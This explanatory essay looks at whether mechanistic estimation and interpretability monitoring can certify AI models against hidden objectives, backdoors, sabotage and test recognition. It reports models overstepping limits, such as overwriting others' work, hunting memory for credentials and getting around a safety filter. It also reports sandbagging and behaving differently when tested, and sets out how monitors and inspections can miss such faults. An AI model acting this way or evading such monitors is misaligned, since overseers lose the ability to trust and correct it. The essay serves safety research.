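An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so once we know that the last gate is an OR, each TRUE output carries only 0.415 bits of surprise. Knowing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces this by itself. Combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it implies that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs. One of them is therefore always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

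The calculation resembles the one in the description-length bounds, where a longer description helps only if it fits the data well enough to offset its extra length. ARC knows that 23 bits is about the best possible in this example because it built the circuit by negating a random half. For a trained network, researchers would have to compare the total with the amount of optimisation that went into training, and a large gap would suggest that some structure was still missing.

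### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. This goal is based on a belief, called the matching sampling principle, that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a conjecture.

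ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, low loss on 100 random inputs isn't grounds for concluding that a model's average loss is low. The rule also applies within the model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't justify assuming that they correlate on other inputs. This matters for hidden objectives because a model that recognises tests could behave well on every sample.

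ARC illustrates the difference with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number. For example, λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 random numbers and get +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. For the mechanistic estimate, we presume that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so we start at 0. Each value we calculate changes only that number's contribution, so the final estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

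If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. A sample of 1,000 is typically wrong by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer. Mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half the time, but not the presumption of independence. If the presumptions were badly wrong, a larger sample would reveal the true average, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until we had checked a large share of the billion numbers. ARC replies that any such failure would have a structural reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as advice. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle.

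### Following a distribution through a small network

ARC's best-developed estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to every result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output for Gaussian inputs without running any of them through the network. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian.

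Take a network with two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer calculates 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and x₁, and replaces negative values with zero. The second layer takes the first result minus half the second, and again replaces a negative value with zero. Using only means, variances and covariances, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
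2. After the first weights, the two values still have mean 0 and variance 1, but their covariance is 0.6.
3. Replacing negative values with zero gives each a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, with a covariance of 0.18.
4. Subtracting half the second from the first gives a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.25.
5. If this value followed a Gaussian distribution, its average after replacing negatives with zero would be 0.31.

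The true answer is 0.26, so the estimate is about a fifth too high. The error occurs because the value in step 4 is exactly zero on about 35% of inputs, which a Gaussian variable never is. Higher cumulants would capture some of this difference from a Gaussian. The error is also much smaller in a wide network, where each value is a sum of hundreds of small terms and so is closer to Gaussian.

Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to order K. They approximate the nonlinear function with polynomials and drop the terms that should be small. This works for pairs of different neurons, because their covariance is usually small in a wide network and its powers shrink quickly. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so they have to add a correction that treats repeated neurons more exactly. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.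 With both corrections, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

### Results for random networks

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial nonlinearities, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so for large n the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n.

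Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks of width 256 with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, and used about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less, and with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The theory implies that a wider network would restore the advantage, but Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on other steps.

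The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last nonlinearity so that the network's average output became the probability that some value exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities about a hundred times smaller than that threshold, and it beat the other methods until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

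All these results are for weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and the theorems bound the error only on average over such draws. Training makes weights depend on one another, so the guarantees don't apply to a trained network. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suspect that the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random. They list both trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimators, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, but it also uses random networks.

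### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's earlier experiments did use trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 tokens whose probability of being the model's top-ranked output was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

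Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the rare token, then correct the estimate for the effect of the search. The third, quadratic logit decomposition, is closer to a heuristic explanation. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can therefore pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, turning 65,536 runs into about four billion artificial ones. If the token appears only when both parts are unusual in the right way, some of these pairs may produce it even though none of the original runs did.

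The scores below are averages over the eight distributions, and lower is better. A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4. The best constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, one token position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
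| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The method that presumes independence did better than sampling but worse than both kinds of search. With many more runs, it improved and then levelled off, still behind the search methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that the presumption itself limits the method, so even in these tiny trained models the two parts were related in ways that affected the estimates.

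Search only works if it finds an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a given output. Treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of how likely a given output is. A model that shows the behaviour only when it receives an obscure signal could be a similar case.

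The scores also depend on a correction that nobody could apply in practice. The search methods often returned zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton rescaled all the estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this correction with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They also propose a method that approaches the rare output in stages, so that nine stages with a one in ten chance each would give a probability of one in a billion. This method beat the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally.

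When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Overestimates are the safer error for a certificate, since they lead to false alarms instead of misses. But this bias arises because a presumption fails, and it might not go the same way in another model. Parulekar and Liu's method also relies on a presumption of independence, in the distribution it fits to the activations, and they trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

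### What the estimate takes for granted

Unlike any test set, a mechanistic estimate would not depend on unseen inputs resembling seen ones. Developers would also not need to establish either that a model has no hidden objective or that it belongs to a simple class. To learn about shifted inputs, they could describe the new distribution and recalculate the estimate. To look for a model that behaves well only in testing, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, however small. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that a harmless model couldn't meet it by accident.

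The method needs several new premises. One is that the errors in its heuristic steps mostly cancel, so that an estimate built from a thousand small presumptions is still accurate. In a trained network, they may not cancel. ARC tries to break its estimates into simple, unrelated terms so that the parts of a model "can't conspire". Deception depends on how components interact, so examining each neuron separately would not reveal it.

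Another premise is that someone can find the structure that training puts into the weights. ARC admits that it has no complete way to write such structure down and does not fully understand any non-trivial example. One of its researchers says that finding good toy examples would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

Estimating a network's behaviour also requires modelling its input distribution. No analysis of weights can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC accepts learning the distribution from samples. ARC justifies this by arguing that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. For example, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, a program can estimate the mean from samples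 and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. ARC says it has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem.

Finally, the result is an estimate, not a bound. Wu and colleagues know their average squared error over random networks. A developer with one trained network would need to know how likely the estimate is to be far too low, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

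### Judging whether an output is good for the right reasons

ARC has also considered using explanations to check individual outputs, an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and during training the cameras normally show the diamond in its place. The explanation would be that the system keeps thieves out. If the cameras one day show the diamond because the system has tampered with them, that explanation no longer accounts for the picture, and the detector should raise an alarm.

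Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation does something similar for simple tasks by checking whether the network uses a known mechanism on a given prompt. ARC wants a general version that does not require a person to understand the mechanism. According to ARC's researcher, this would solve deceptive behaviour and cheating on rewards, but nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

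### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. He later gave its ambitious version about a zero chance of success, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought the work might produce useful techniques along the way.

His main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the training data contains that sequence, and studying the weights can't explain it further. But if ARC accepts this as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact too. He also feared that a program searching for explanations would look for the wrong ones. For example, given a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the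 Earth, the program might rediscover gravity.

A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about how a network computes, and accepts brute facts only about the data. It would choose the simplest facts that suffice, such as "Obama follows Barack", rather than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. It would also look for one explanation of the whole network, roughly the same size as the network, so it would no longer have to decide which behaviours to explain. The researcher acknowledged that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. Another member of ARC had earlier conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem of brute facts.

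Matolcsi had separate doubts about estimating low probabilities. Suppose a model does something terrible only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 8 in a trillion that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and that correlation is a fact about people. ARC usually answered that its estimates only need to be as good as the model's knowledge, but Matolcsi said he never understood what this meant.

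Some triggers might also be impossible to include in any test distribution. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody can yet factor. Any distribution written today would give those factors a negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe would then be so close to zero that training the model to reduce it would have no effect. Matolcsi said that ARC recognised this problem and that he knew of no proposed solution.

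### When finished weights reveal nothing

A more basic limit comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspection could reveal little beyond what the network does on the inputs the inspector tries, so a rare fault could stay hidden from any efficient method of reading the weights.

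Ordinary training may never produce worst-case weights like these, but a certificate that must hold for every possible network has to allow for them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, before it can be hidden. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not do this. Matolcsi noted that developers who build on an older model face a similar difficulty and might have to train a new one from scratch.

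Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the limit through a game about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
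4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide whether to accept or reject.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw labelled examples from it. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

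Let d be the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half (the result of guessing) if that is larger. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games if the constant is 1. The defender predicts the function's value on the given input from a small set of labelled examples, repeats this with fresh examples, and rejects if most predictions disagree with the actual value. The sets must be small so that they rarely include an input on which f and f* differ.

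With realistic computing power, whether a defence is possible depends on the class. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable, though some defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers essentially every program that runs in a reasonable time. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect polynomial-size decision trees in the time it takes to evaluate one tree, which is faster than learning the tree from examples.

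These results apply to checking one input while the model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose that setting because earlier cryptographic work had constructed backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the model alone, and a certificate issued before release would have to detect them. Their positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random, since an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily. If a model developed a hidden objective in training, the cue it responds to might not be random in this sense.

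## Interpretability evidence in developers' safety arguments

Christiano and colleagues' defences check each input while a model is in use. A safety case that Anthropic sketched in 2024 also relies on checks during use, but these monitor the model's internal features. It is one of three sketches for a future model whose developers can no longer argue that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical and comes from experiments that are assumed to go well, so the sketch serves as a list of what developers would need to find.

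### What the sketch claims

The imagined developers can't rule out that their model is capable of sabotage. It might harm the organisation that uses it through many small actions, such as adding subtle flaws to software. It might behave differently in tests from how it will behave in use. Or it might undermine oversight, for example by scoring an unsafe model favourably so that the developers release it. The interpretability sketch makes two claims about these threats:

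1. The model cannot sabotage the organisation or its oversight without setting off alarms that respond to its internal features.
2. The model cannot adjust its apparent abilities or motives to whether it is in a test without the developers catching it.

The first claim requires only that the developers would notice if the model acted on a hidden objective. This is a weaker premise than the model having no hidden objective, as is the exploration guarantee in the debate safety case. The second claim is a form of stability under the shift from tests to real use, and it also doesn't require the model to have no hidden objective.

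To support the first claim, the developers train sparse autoencoders or something similar on every layer and list concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker model that has shown no sign of being capable of sabotage labels the features, and people review those that match the list. When a feature of moderate concern, such as deception, is active, the developers study a sample of the conversations in which it occurs. When a feature of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, is active, the session ends immediately. If such features activate more than a handful of times, the developers go back to a weaker model.

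For the second claim, the developers run each test in two versions. One opens with a statement that this is a test, the other with a statement that the model is talking to a real person and nobody is watching. The developers steer the model in both versions by adding a direction related to truth to its activations as it runs, so the model should treat the opening statement as true. A model that hid its abilities in tests would score higher in the second version, and a model that only pretended to be well-behaved would misbehave there. In the sketch, the model neither scores higher nor misbehaves in the second version.

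The developers then check the method on three models they have deliberately made misaligned. Some features of concern are active every time these models misbehave, none are active in harmless situations, and switching them off prevents the harm. Three models are too few to be strong evidence, because a method that missed half of all misaligned models would still catch all three one time in eight. The sketch therefore adds a contest in which a red team trains more misaligned models and has to explain how each fault could plausibly arise in real training. The red team knows the method but not the specific features, and the developers catch all of its models.

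The sketch also addresses Ladner and Althoff's worry that an autoencoder may have no feature for an unsafe concept. The developers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many examples of a concept an autoencoder needs to learn a feature for it. Suppose the numbers are 500 and 100. A random fifth of the model's training text would contain about 100 of the 500 examples, so training the autoencoder on somewhat more than a fifth should be enough. This assumes that misalignment takes at least as many examples to arise naturally as a backdoor takes to plant deliberately.

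### What the sketch takes for granted

The sketch needs a set of features that are active when the model plans harm and almost never otherwise. Anthropic doubts that such a set exists, because a feature for intending harm could also be active when the model writes about Voldemort. A feature may be a bad sign only in some circuits. The features also have to keep their meaning through a long conversation, during which the model's representations might change. Steering has to convince the model without making its activations so unusual that it behaves abnormally.

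Another assumption is that nothing has taught the model to avoid triggering the alarms. The developers therefore never use the features in training, because a model penalised for activating a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it. This rule could mean giving up a useful training method.

The deliberately misaligned models also have to resemble models that become misaligned unintentionally. Szablewski and colleagues found that detection rates dropped under more realistic training, which is a reason to doubt this resemblance. The red-team contest has no agreed standard of success. For example, it is unclear who would have won overall if the red team won one round and the developers then improved their method and won every later round.

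Anthropic thought that none of the three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage. It set no probability bounds because the evidence needed to derive them did not yet exist, and it considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview in training

Anthropic has since carried out parts of this programme on real models and reported the results in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists investigations of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in its alignment assessment. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes much more extensive work on internals, mostly those of early versions of the model.

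During the later stages of training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and recorded how active certain autoencoder features became, including those for deception and for cheating on tasks. It flagged a transcript if a feature reached the top 1% of values in a comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceptive characters. People then read the most worrying groups.

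In one flagged episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, and a grader who saw only the result would not have seen this activation and might not have objected. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. Anthropic presents such episodes as case studies and as evidence that the monitoring is useful, which is a modest and fair claim. It sometimes fixed the training problems that the monitoring uncovered, but it never trained the model on the feature activations, which is also the sketch's rule.

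### Explaining destructive actions

Anthropic also investigated actions that people had already seen. An earlier version of the model, while helping Anthropic's staff with programming, sometimes took unauthorised actions that were hard to reverse, such as overwriting another developer's work. Anthropic cut the transcripts just before these actions and had the model continue them many times, with and without steering.

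Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as caution and perfectionism, had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion was also more active on average before destructive actions than before harmless ones. The steering results therefore support the explanation of this known fault, but they don't establish that the model has no others.

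Some results suggest that the sketch is too simple. In one transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not been given, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening this feature reduced the searching because the model did the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it reduced the searching because the model identified the danger and refused. In other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely. An active feature of concern can therefore precede either misconduct or a refusal, and switching it off might sometimes stop the model from refusing. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training. This weakens the case for the less laborious of the sketch's two ways of validating features, which is to learn them once, from the model's initial training, and rely on them afterwards.

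It is also hard to infer a model's motive from its features. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting at launch instead. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to summarise another model's activations in words, and its summaries presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would need to distinguish the two, and could not rely on the verbalizer to do so because it can invent details.

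### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests, so developers who rely on behavioural evidence also need to assume that recognising a test doesn't change what the model does.

Reading what a model writes is an unreliable way to check whether it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic cautioned, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that further analysis suggested the model could often recognise tests without mentioning it. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal recognition that never appears in the text.

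Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's replies in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, after removing conversations that mentioned testing. The verbalizer's output showed no sign that the model recognised a test in 83.0% of the remaining replies, showed some sign in 7.6%, and was ambiguous in 9.4%. In most of the 7.6%, the model never mentioned a test. For example, it refused to help buy enriched uranium, citing nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described a safety evaluation. Signs of recognition were especially common when a scenario threatened the model with shutdown or gave it great autonomy in a high-stakes situation.

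As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 replies from real programming sessions and found signs of recognition in only seven (roughly 0.3%), so the verbalizer is unlikely to be describing everything as a test. But a second tool, a probe trained on prompts with and without a statement that they were tests, was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 7.6%.

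Anthropic then tested whether this recognition affects the model's behaviour. It steered an early version of the model away from three directions representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently under observation. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

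This is the closest Anthropic's published work on Mythos Preview comes to establishing a premise, because the intervention addresses the question on which the behavioural evidence depends. The result is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic kept the steering weak because stronger steering produced degenerate text, so the model may still have recognised many of the tests. A small change in behaviour could mean that recognition has little influence or that the steering only partly removed recognition.

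Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic now has an investigator with interpretability tools review each test transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognition of the test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. These figures count whole transcripts and use a different method, so they can't be compared with the 7.6%.

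cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 barely estimates how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The omission matters because the effect could be small or very large. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests that it recognises, and it recognises a random 43% of them. A measured failure rate of 1% would then correspond to about 1.8% in use, which is tolerable for many purposes. But if it recognised every test about being shut down, the measured rate for those tests would be zero whatever the model did when someone really tried to shut it down.

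### How much the conclusions rely on inspection

Anthropic's overall risk ratings seem to depend little on these findings. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, yet the card, as later corrected, rates the risk from misalignment as "very low". By September the rating for new models had risen to "low". The card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the company's greater uncertainty to recent incident disclosures about models' observed behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

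Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives as its main alignment result the model's score on the company's automated audit, a behavioural test, which is the best so far. Anthropic's later figures show that recognition shaped a choice in 36% of the model's transcripts in this kind of test. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research but did not attempt to assess its alignment.

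Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 claims that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, which is close to the premise of no hidden objective. It argues that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make such goals unlikely, that the alignment assessment found none, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment. It discusses the model's recognition of tests under the third point. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. It also reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. For both models, interpretability is at most one of several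 lines of evidence, and the conclusion could hold without it.

Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI's models. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for that model thin compared with Anthropic's and doubts that the tests it reports would have revealed new alignment problems.

In its account of inspecting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives no miss rate. The top-1% threshold controls how many ordinary transcripts the monitoring flags, but not how many worrying ones it misses. The closest thing to a false-alarm rate is the 0.3% from the control, and Anthropic warns that it could be higher in real, higher-stakes situations. To measure a miss rate for test recognition, researchers would need cases in which the model is known to have silently recognised a test, but the only evidence of silent recognition comes from the tools whose accuracy is in question. They could train a model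 to have this recognition, as they have done with objectives, but would then have to show that natural recognition looks the same inside the model. Anthropic doesn't connect any of these findings to a formal bound, and could not do so without a miss rate.

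## How reliable the inspection would have to be

A short calculation connects a miss rate to a formal bound. Suppose that, according to a theorem, a model's error stays below some level with probability at least 1 − δ if a certain premise holds. The developer can't prove the premise, so an inspector examines each candidate model, and the developer releases only those that pass. Let π be the probability, before inspection, that the premise is false for a candidate, and let m be the miss rate. A released model can then violate the bound in two ways:

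1. The premise is true, but the training sample was unlucky. The theorem limits the probability of this to δ.
2. The premise is false and the inspection passed the model anyway. The probability of this is π·m.

Adding them gives the error budget:

P(a candidate is released and violates the bound) ≤ δ + π·m.

This is an upper limit, because a model may meet the bound even when the premise is false. For example, a learner that assumes Gaussian data may still work well on data that are not Gaussian. The budget also covers all candidates, including the rejected ones. To find the risk for a model that has passed, we divide by the share that pass, which also depends on the false-alarm rate, f.

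### A worked example

Suppose that π is 0.1, m is 0.1 and f is 0.05. Out of 10,000 candidates, the premise is false for 1,000, and the inspection passes 100 of these. It is true for the other 9,000, and the inspection passes 8,550. So 8,650 models pass, and the premise is false for 100 of them, or about 1.2%. In symbols,

P(premise false, given a pass) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

The inspection has reduced the risk from 10% to 1.2%. This reduction is useful, but the remaining risk is still high for a certificate. If δ is 0.01, the chance that a released model violates the bound could be as high as 2.3%.

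The false-alarm rate has little effect on this risk. If the inspection rejected half of all sound models instead of 5%, the risk would rise only from 1.2% to 2.2%. False alarms mainly cost money, but they could cost a lot. The research agent trained by debate goes through about 1,000 successive sets of weights, so an inspector who checked each one with a 5% false-alarm rate would stop a sound agent about 50 times.

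### How many test models it would take

Reducing the risk from 1.2% to 1 in 10,000 would take a miss rate of about 0.00086. Researchers would have to demonstrate that rate on test models for which they know the premise is false. An inspection with miss rate m catches all of n independent test models with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than m, this probability has to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/m test models, or about 3,500 here. If the inspection misses one of the test models, the number required rises to about 5,500.

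AuditBench, the largest of the auditing collections described earlier, has 56 models. Even if an auditor caught the planted behaviour in all 56, this would show only that its miss rate is probably below 5.2%. The best tool tested on AuditBench misses the behaviour in 42% of runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result from such a tool would lower a 10% risk to 4.7%.

Reducing δ is much easier than reducing the inspection's miss rate. With a test set of 10,000 examples, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens the margin only from 0.015 to 0.021, because the margin depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. But demonstrating a miss rate a hundred times lower takes a hundred times as many test models. The inspection will therefore probably contribute most of the remaining risk in any realistic certificate.

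The number of test models also depends heavily on π. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.05:

| Chance that the premise is false before inspection (π) | Chance after a pass, if m = 0.1 | Miss rate needed for 1 in 10,000 | Test models needed, with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.095 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.0094 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00086 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 0.000095 | 31,500 |

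People disagree about π by at least this much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some people find the theoretical arguments for deceptive or power-seeking AI thoroughly compelling, while others find them "laughably unconvincing". He sympathised with both reactions because nobody had yet found deceptive or power-seeking thoughts in a model in a truly realistic setting. Anthropic's risk ratings, "very low" and later "low", don't give a value for π either.

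An inspector can avoid the dispute by reporting only how much a pass changes the odds that the premise is false. A pass multiplies those odds by m/(1 − f), whatever they were before. In the worked example, the factor is 0.105, so a pass divides the odds by about 9.5. Readers can apply the factor to the odds implied by their own estimate of π. Someone who starts at 0.001 will be nearly satisfied after a pass, but mainly because they already thought the premise was very likely true.

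### Unfamiliar faults and shared blind spots

The 3,500 test models have to be independent. Fine-tuning thousands of copies of one model to show the same fourteen behaviours would not achieve this, just as copying 50 student records ten times would not produce 500 independent records. If the independent samples are the behaviours rather than the models, an auditor that catches all fourteen has shown only that its miss rate is probably below 19%.

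The test models also have to resemble the models that developers are worried about. Suppose that nine in ten natural faults look like the planted ones, and the inspection misses 0.086% of those but half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 5%, and the risk for a model that passes is 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 10,000. Developers could not detect this from the 3,500 successful tests. Detection rates for planted quirks have already fallen from about 41% to 11% when researchers used a more realistic training method.

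Combining several weaker inspections may not remove the need for so many test models, because the inspections can all miss the same faults. If three inspections each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss only one fault in a thousand. But if 5% of faults leave no trace in the features that all three rely on, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 5%, however many inspections of those features a developer adds. Each inspection also adds false alarms. Three that each reject 5% of sound models independently would together reject about 14%.

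Inspection is more valuable alongside methods that fail for different reasons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recommends it for this reason in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), calling it a "de-correlated signal" that can add to behavioural tests. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well, but inspecting its activations may show that it recognised the test. Multiplying the two methods' miss rates to estimate how often both would fail assumes that their failures are independent, and nobody has measured how much those failures overlap.

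### Training until a model passes

A developer whose model fails an inspection will probably try again. If the developer discards it and independently trains a new one, the risk for the first model that passes is still 1.2%, because each new candidate faces the same odds. But a long run of failures would suggest that π was set too low. With the numbers above, only 13.5% of candidates should fail, so a developer who sees nine failures in a row should suspect the training method.

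The risk is higher if the developer keeps the failed model and adjusts it until it passes. Suppose the adjustments leave the fault in place, and each of ten versions has an independent 10% chance of passing. A faulty model then has a 65% chance of passing at some point. Almost all sound models pass too, so the chance that a passing model is faulty rises to about 6.7%. Training directly against the inspection, which Anthropic's safety case sketch rules out, could be worse.

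This is a problem for one use Amodei has in mind. He compares inspection to a brain scan that a doctor uses to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and check whether the treatment is working. The comparison holds if the treatment acts on the disease. But if developers choose a change to the model because it improves the inspection result, the miss rate they measured beforehand no longer applies. They could reserve a second inspection and use it only once, like a test set, provided it doesn't miss the same problems as the first.

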